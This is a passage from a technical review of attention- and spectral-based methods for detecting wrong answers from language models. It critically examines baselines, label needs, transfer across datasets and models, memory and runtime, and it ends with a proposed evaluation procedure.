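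Binkowski and colleagues compared LapEigvals only with other attention-based detectors. Their SinkProbe study compared seven such detectors but also left out hidden-state probes and output probabilities. The evidence on what attention adds beyond these signals therefore comes from other work.

### Attention, hidden states and sampling

Ostmeier and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the HeadEntropy study, where they scored every method on the same answers. Without training, HeadEntropy's average lead over next-token entropy was 0.18 on MATH and 0.12 on MedMCQA, but only 0.01 to 0.08 on the other three datasets. MATH and MedMCQA require long reasoning, so some of its lead there may come from recognising answers that hit the token limit.

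Trained probes on HeadEntropy's features and on the hidden states did equally well on familiar datasets, but equal scores don't tell us whether the two probes catch the same errors. Suppose two scores each separate right and wrong answers by a Cohen's d of 1, and have a correlation of ρ within each group. Their average then has a separation of

$$d_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Combining them raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 if ρ is 0, but only to 0.77 if ρ is 0.9. Ostmeier and colleagues didn't report a probe trained on both sets of features, which would have shown how much the attention features add.

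Frasca and colleagues did combine attention with hidden states in CHARM, their neural network on the attention graph. With both inputs, CHARM scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than a hidden-state probe on three sets of whole answers and slightly lower on two sets of single tokens. CHARM is also a more flexible classifier than the probe, so even those small gains may not come from attention.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi et al., 2025) reports that the eigenvalues of hidden states work better than LapEigvals. Its detector takes the hidden states of the most recent tokens from several layers, computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and passes 22 summary statistics to a small recurrent network as the model generates text. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 on HaluEval for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

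However, the two classes in this experiment differ in more than correctness. For each passage, the model answered either the question that belonged to it or an unrelated question written by another model, and Ettori and colleagues labelled the answers to unrelated questions as hallucinations. A detector could do well by detecting the mismatch between question and passage, which is present before the model answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of which signal is better at finding wrong answers to ordinary questions.

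Comparisons with repeated sampling are weaker still. Ostmeier and colleagues compare their trained probe's score of 0.879 on TriviaQA with published scores of 0.828 and 0.748 for two methods that sample several answers. They rightly call this a loose comparison, because the figures come from different experiments. Their probe also had 30,000 training questions, whereas methods based on agreement between samples usually need no labels. TOHA beat SelfCheckGPT in most cases, and that comparison was fairer because both methods scored the same answers.

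### Choosing one proof out of 16

Noël's experiment with 16 proofs per theorem also tests whether HFER is useful alongside the model's own probabilities. The full results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Theorems with a correct choice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | – |
| Token entropy | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| Log-probability and HFER combined | 37.1% | 0.988 |

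The combined method puts both scores on a common scale and subtracts HFER from log-probability. A small example shows how HFER can choose better than log-probability despite its lower AUROC. Two scores, A and B, each rank eight proofs of two theorems, with 8 the most favourable rank:

| | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, score A | 7, 6, 5 | 8 |
| Theorem 2, score A | 3 | 4, 2, 1 |
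| Theorem 1, score B | 7, 3, 2 | 4 |
| Theorem 2, score B | 8 | 6, 5, 1 |

Score A ranks the correct proof higher in 11 of the 16 pairs of correct and wrong proofs, an AUROC of 0.69, but its top-ranked proof of each theorem is wrong. Score B has a lower AUROC of 0.63, from 10 pairs, yet its top-ranked proof is correct for both theorems. Score A gets most of its AUROC by ranking proofs of the easier theorem above proofs of the harder one. Score B ranks two correct proofs of theorem 1 below the wrong one, but this doesn't matter because only the top proof of each theorem counts.

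In Noël's experiment, pairs of proofs from different theorems should dominate the AUROC even more. There are 16 proofs for each of 488 theorems, so at most about 0.2% of the pairs behind an AUROC are two proofs of the same theorem. The AUROCs may not come from these proofs, though. HFER's 0.962 also appears in Noël's comparison with supervised probes, so it may come from the main set of 454 proofs.

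Noël's own explanation, that HFER catches errors the model makes confidently, may also be partly right, but the paper doesn't count such proofs.

The combined result is the best evidence that HFER adds something to log-probability. Its 7.3-point lead over log-probability would be statistically significant even if the two methods had never succeeded on the same theorem. HFER alone leads by 4.4 points, which is significant only if HFER and log-probability had different outcomes on fewer than about 120 theorems. The paper doesn't report how often their outcomes differed. Noël calls the two signals "orthogonally complementary", which overstates their independence. If the scores follow bell curves, the combined AUROC of 0.988 implies a correlation of about 0.4 between them, whereas uncorrelated scores would have reached 0.996.

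On Phi-3.5-mini, HFER chose a correct proof for 37.8% of theorems, compared with 31.2% for log-probability. Noël takes this as confirmation that the gain grows with the size of the spectral effect, because d is 3.30 for Phi and 3.00 for Llama. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the 3.30 is for smoothness, not HFER.

A person who has Lean can check all 16 proofs and keep one that passes. Reranking would be useful in formal mathematics only if checking were much slower than computing HFER, and Noël doesn't report how long Lean took. Reranking would be more useful for informal arguments, which have no such checker, but the spectral effect was much weaker there.

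### How many labels HFER needs

Noël also compared HFER with two probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. An existing hallucination probe, trained on "millions" of labels according to the paper, reached an AUROC of 0.981. Noël's own linear probe, trained on 363 proofs, reached 0.949. HFER reached 0.962 with 50 labelled proofs and 0.923 with none.

Noël claims in the abstract that HFER reaches 98% of a supervised probe's AUROC "with zero labels", but that figure is for the version with 50 labels (0.962/0.981). Without labels, it reaches 94%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so Noël must have used the 50 labels for more than setting one, probably for selecting the layer. The reranking may also have relied on labels, because Noël describes it as zero-shot but gives HFER's 50-label AUROC there.

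HFER's lead of 0.013 over the probe trained on 363 labels is too small to mean much. Those 363 proofs are 80% of the main set, which leaves only 91 for testing, so the standard error is about 0.025, nearly twice the lead. If the comparison used the labels that Noël revised after looking at the spectral results, HFER also had an unfair advantage.

HFER depends on the hidden states as well as the attention graph. One could isolate attention's contribution by recomputing HFER on a graph that links each token only to its neighbours. If the AUROC stayed the same, HFER's ability to detect errors would come from the hidden states.

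### Moving to other questions

A trained detector will meet questions unlike those in its training set. Binkowski and colleagues tested this for LapEigvals by training a probe on each of six question sets and testing it on all of them. Each row shows the training set, and the AUROCs are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
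| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
| HaluEval | 0.685 | 0.873 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.595 |
| NQ-Open | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.564 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.673 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.889 | 0.522 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | 0.829 |

Leaving out TruthfulQA, LapEigvals' average fell from 0.84 on questions from the training dataset to 0.77 on questions from another. The two self-attention probes dropped slightly more, to about 0.70. Much of LapEigvals' signal therefore carries over between sets of factual questions. It carries over poorly to CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage, and hardly at all to or from TruthfulQA. The small training set of about 650 answers could explain why the TruthfulQA probe fails on other datasets, but not why probes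 trained on thousands of other answers fail on TruthfulQA.

Only the questions changed in these tests; the answering model, judge and temperature stayed the same. A probe might also transfer because wrong answers differ in length from right ones in the same way across several datasets. Computing length-controlled AUROC for the transferred probes would test this.

Ostmeier and colleagues report transfer for four kinds of probe. ICR scores, one of the four, track how hidden states change between layers.

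| Input to the probe | AUROC, same dataset | Average drop on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.867 | 0.131 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.818 | 0.176 |
| ICR scores | 0.767 | 0.274 |
| Hidden states | 0.868 | 0.299 |

If these figures are right, the robustness of attention features to new questions is a better reason to use them than their accuracy on familiar questions. But a drop of 0.299 would leave the hidden-state probe at about 0.57, which matches neither of the two conflicting scores the paper gives elsewhere. Someone needs to recompute the probe's score before anyone relies on the comparison.

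### Moving to other models

Unlike a LapEigvals probe, a threshold on HFER can be applied to a model with a different number of layers and heads, but Noël found that a value that worked well for one model didn't work for others. The threshold that classified 94.1% of proofs correctly for Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 52.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 51.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. Calling every proof invalid would have been correct on 55%, 59% and 55%, respectively.

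Noël attributes the failure to differences in scale and says that the direction of the effect and the useful layers still transfer. The failed thresholds can't show this. If HFER ranked the proofs equally well in every model but its values were twice as high in one of them, accuracy at a fixed threshold would drop sharply there and AUROC would stay the same. Reporting the AUROC on each new model, with the layer and direction fixed in advance, would show whether only the scale changed or the ranking also got worse. It isn't obvious how to fix the layer, though, because the Llama-3.1-8B threshold applied to layer 30, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has 16. Noël doesn't say which layers were used instead.

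According to Noël, about 50 labelled examples are enough to recalibrate the threshold for a new model, but the table he cites for this contains only the failed transfers. The one relevant result, 91.8% accuracy after calibrating on 50 proofs, comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the model the method already worked on.

Fifty labels may well be enough to set a threshold on a measure chosen beforehand, but they are too few to choose the measure as well. With 25 right and 25 wrong answers, a useless statistic has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.08. Noël searched 160 combinations of measure and layer. If all 160 were useless and independent, and the researcher could choose whether high or low values indicated an error, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.74. The effect would be smaller in practice because real layers resemble one another, but a separate test set is essential.

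The architecture might also change the signal. Noël's evidence that sliding-window attention has an effect is weak, as explained earlier, and HFER still worked in Mistral-7B (|d| = 1.57 at layer 11).

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Noël reports a "sparsity penalty" for such a version of Qwen, but most of it disappears when the models are compared on the same data. Noël compares an effect size (d) of 1.6 for this model, measured on a balanced sample of 100 proofs, with about 3.0 for ordinary models, measured on all 454. On all 454 proofs, the mixture-of-experts model had a d of 2.73, well within the range of 2.09 to 3.30 for the seven ordinary models.

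Noël also says that the best measure shifts to spectral entropy in this model and interprets this as a sign of how the model routes tokens to experts. But spectral entropy and HFER performed almost equally on the balanced sample, with d values of 1.67 and 1.65, and smoothness was best on the full set. The experts also normally replace the part of a layer that follows attention, so entropy computed from the attention graph and hidden states isn't a direct measure of expert routing.

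### Memory

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. For a text of 4,096 tokens, storing every attention matrix at two bytes per number takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 4096^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 34 \text{ GB}$$

The model's weights take another 16 GB, so the weights and attention matrices together would not fit on the 40 GB processor that Noël used. Most of his proofs are under 1,000 tokens, for which the matrices take at most 2 GB. At 10,000 tokens, the matrices would take 205 GB. Hidden states are far smaller, taking about 1 GB for all 32 layers at 4,096 tokens, and a probe on one layer needs only 1/32 of that.

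Processing one layer at a time and discarding its matrices reduces the 34 GB to about 1 GB. The larger obstacle is that fast attention programs never form the matrices. They compute the scores in small blocks, update running totals for each row, and discard each block. The SinkProbe paper acknowledges that efficient use would need a specialised program of this kind.

How hard that is depends on the statistic. HeadEntropy needs only the sum of squared weights in each row, which is

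$$\sum_j p_j^2 = \frac{\sum_j e^{2s_j}}{\left(\sum_j e^{s_j}\right)^2}$$

The program accumulates the sum of exponentials for softmax, so it needs only one more running total, the sum of their squares. If the exponentials in a row are 7, 1 and 2, their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 54, so the sum of the squared attention weights is 54/100 = 0.54. Self-attention is equally simple because it uses one entry per row.

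SinkProbe and LapEigvals need column averages. The program can't add a weight to its column's total until it has summed the weight's whole row, so processing a prompt in blocks requires a second pass over the scores. Generation avoids this problem because the model produces one complete row per token. Graph measures such as HFER are the hardest to compute because they depend on the eigenvectors of the whole graph.

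### Running time

Noël timed the eigendecomposition on an A100, a common data-centre processor:

| Tokens | Full decomposition | Approximation with 50 singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.264 s | 0.060 s |
| 10,000 | 47.3 s | 0.773 s |
| 32,000 (extrapolated) | 5.1 min | 5 s |

The extrapolated time for the full method is too low. Noël says the work grows with the cube of the text's length, so 32,000 tokens should take about 33 times as long as 10,000, or 26 minutes. Even if the time grew only with the square, 32,000 tokens would take eight minutes. These times also appear to be for one graph, so a detector that combined all 32 layers would need about 25 minutes for the full decompositions at 10,000 tokens.

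The approximation is 61 times faster at 10,000 tokens, and Noël says it preserves the "exact topological metrics". But it can't preserve HFER as he describes it. HFER adds up the energy on the upper half of the Laplacian's eigenvectors, or 5,000 of them for a 10,000-token text. The approximation finds 50 extreme singular values, and a singular value alone doesn't determine how much of the hidden states lies in any direction. It also works on the attention matrix A, whose singular values don't determine the Laplacian's eigenvalues.

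A similar calculation on the Laplacian could at least put limits on HFER. Suppose the 50 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues hold 30% of the energy and the 50 with the smallest hold 60%. HFER must then lie between 0.30 and 0.40. Whether the limits are usually that tight would need testing, and Noël reports no comparison between exact and approximate values.

The other graph measures need different amounts of computation. Spectral entropy depends on every eigenvector, so it requires a full decomposition. Smoothness needs only the largest eigenvalue and a sum over pairs of tokens, and the Fiedler value needs only one small eigenvalue. Either would be more practical than spectral entropy for long texts if it detected errors equally well. HeadEntropy doesn't use eigenvectors.

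### Access and size

Outside users can apply these methods only to models with published weights, though a company could use them on its own closed model. Outside users could also run an open model over a closed model's answer, but the attention would then reflect how the open model processes the text, not how the closed model produced it.

Most of the attention studies discussed so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. SinkProbe's largest model had 12 billion and TOHA's had 13 billion. The HeadEntropy study tested the largest model overall, Qwen3-32B, and its untrained score did almost as well there as on the two smaller Qwen3 models. This is mildly encouraging, because the models' accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33% to 69% over the same range of sizes. But the evidence comes from a single model family, has the truncation problem described earlier, and includes no HotpotQA result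 for the largest model.

Even if AUROC doesn't fall in larger models, a detector becomes less useful as errors become rarer. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. If 40% of answers are wrong, 73% of its alarms are correct, but if 5% of answers are wrong, only 17% of its alarms are correct. A detector calibrated on a weak model therefore needs a new threshold for a stronger one, and may also need to be used differently.

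### An order of work for a fair trial

1. Decide what the detector is for. Choosing among several answers calls for a within-question test, while flagging answers for review calls for the false alarm rate at a realistic share of errors.
2. Have the model write its own answers, and save the token probabilities, hidden states and attention statistics from the same run.
3. Set aside test questions, then use the remaining labelled answers to fix the layer, measure, direction and threshold.
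4. Score the simple baselines: answer length, average log-probability, token entropy, and a hidden-state probe trained on the same number of labels.
5. Add the attention statistic to the best combination of these baselines, and report the gain with its uncertainty, controlling for length.
6. Compare it with repeated sampling, giving the time, memory and number of labels each method used.
7. Repeat the test on a different dataset and a larger model, before and after recalibrating with 50 new labels.
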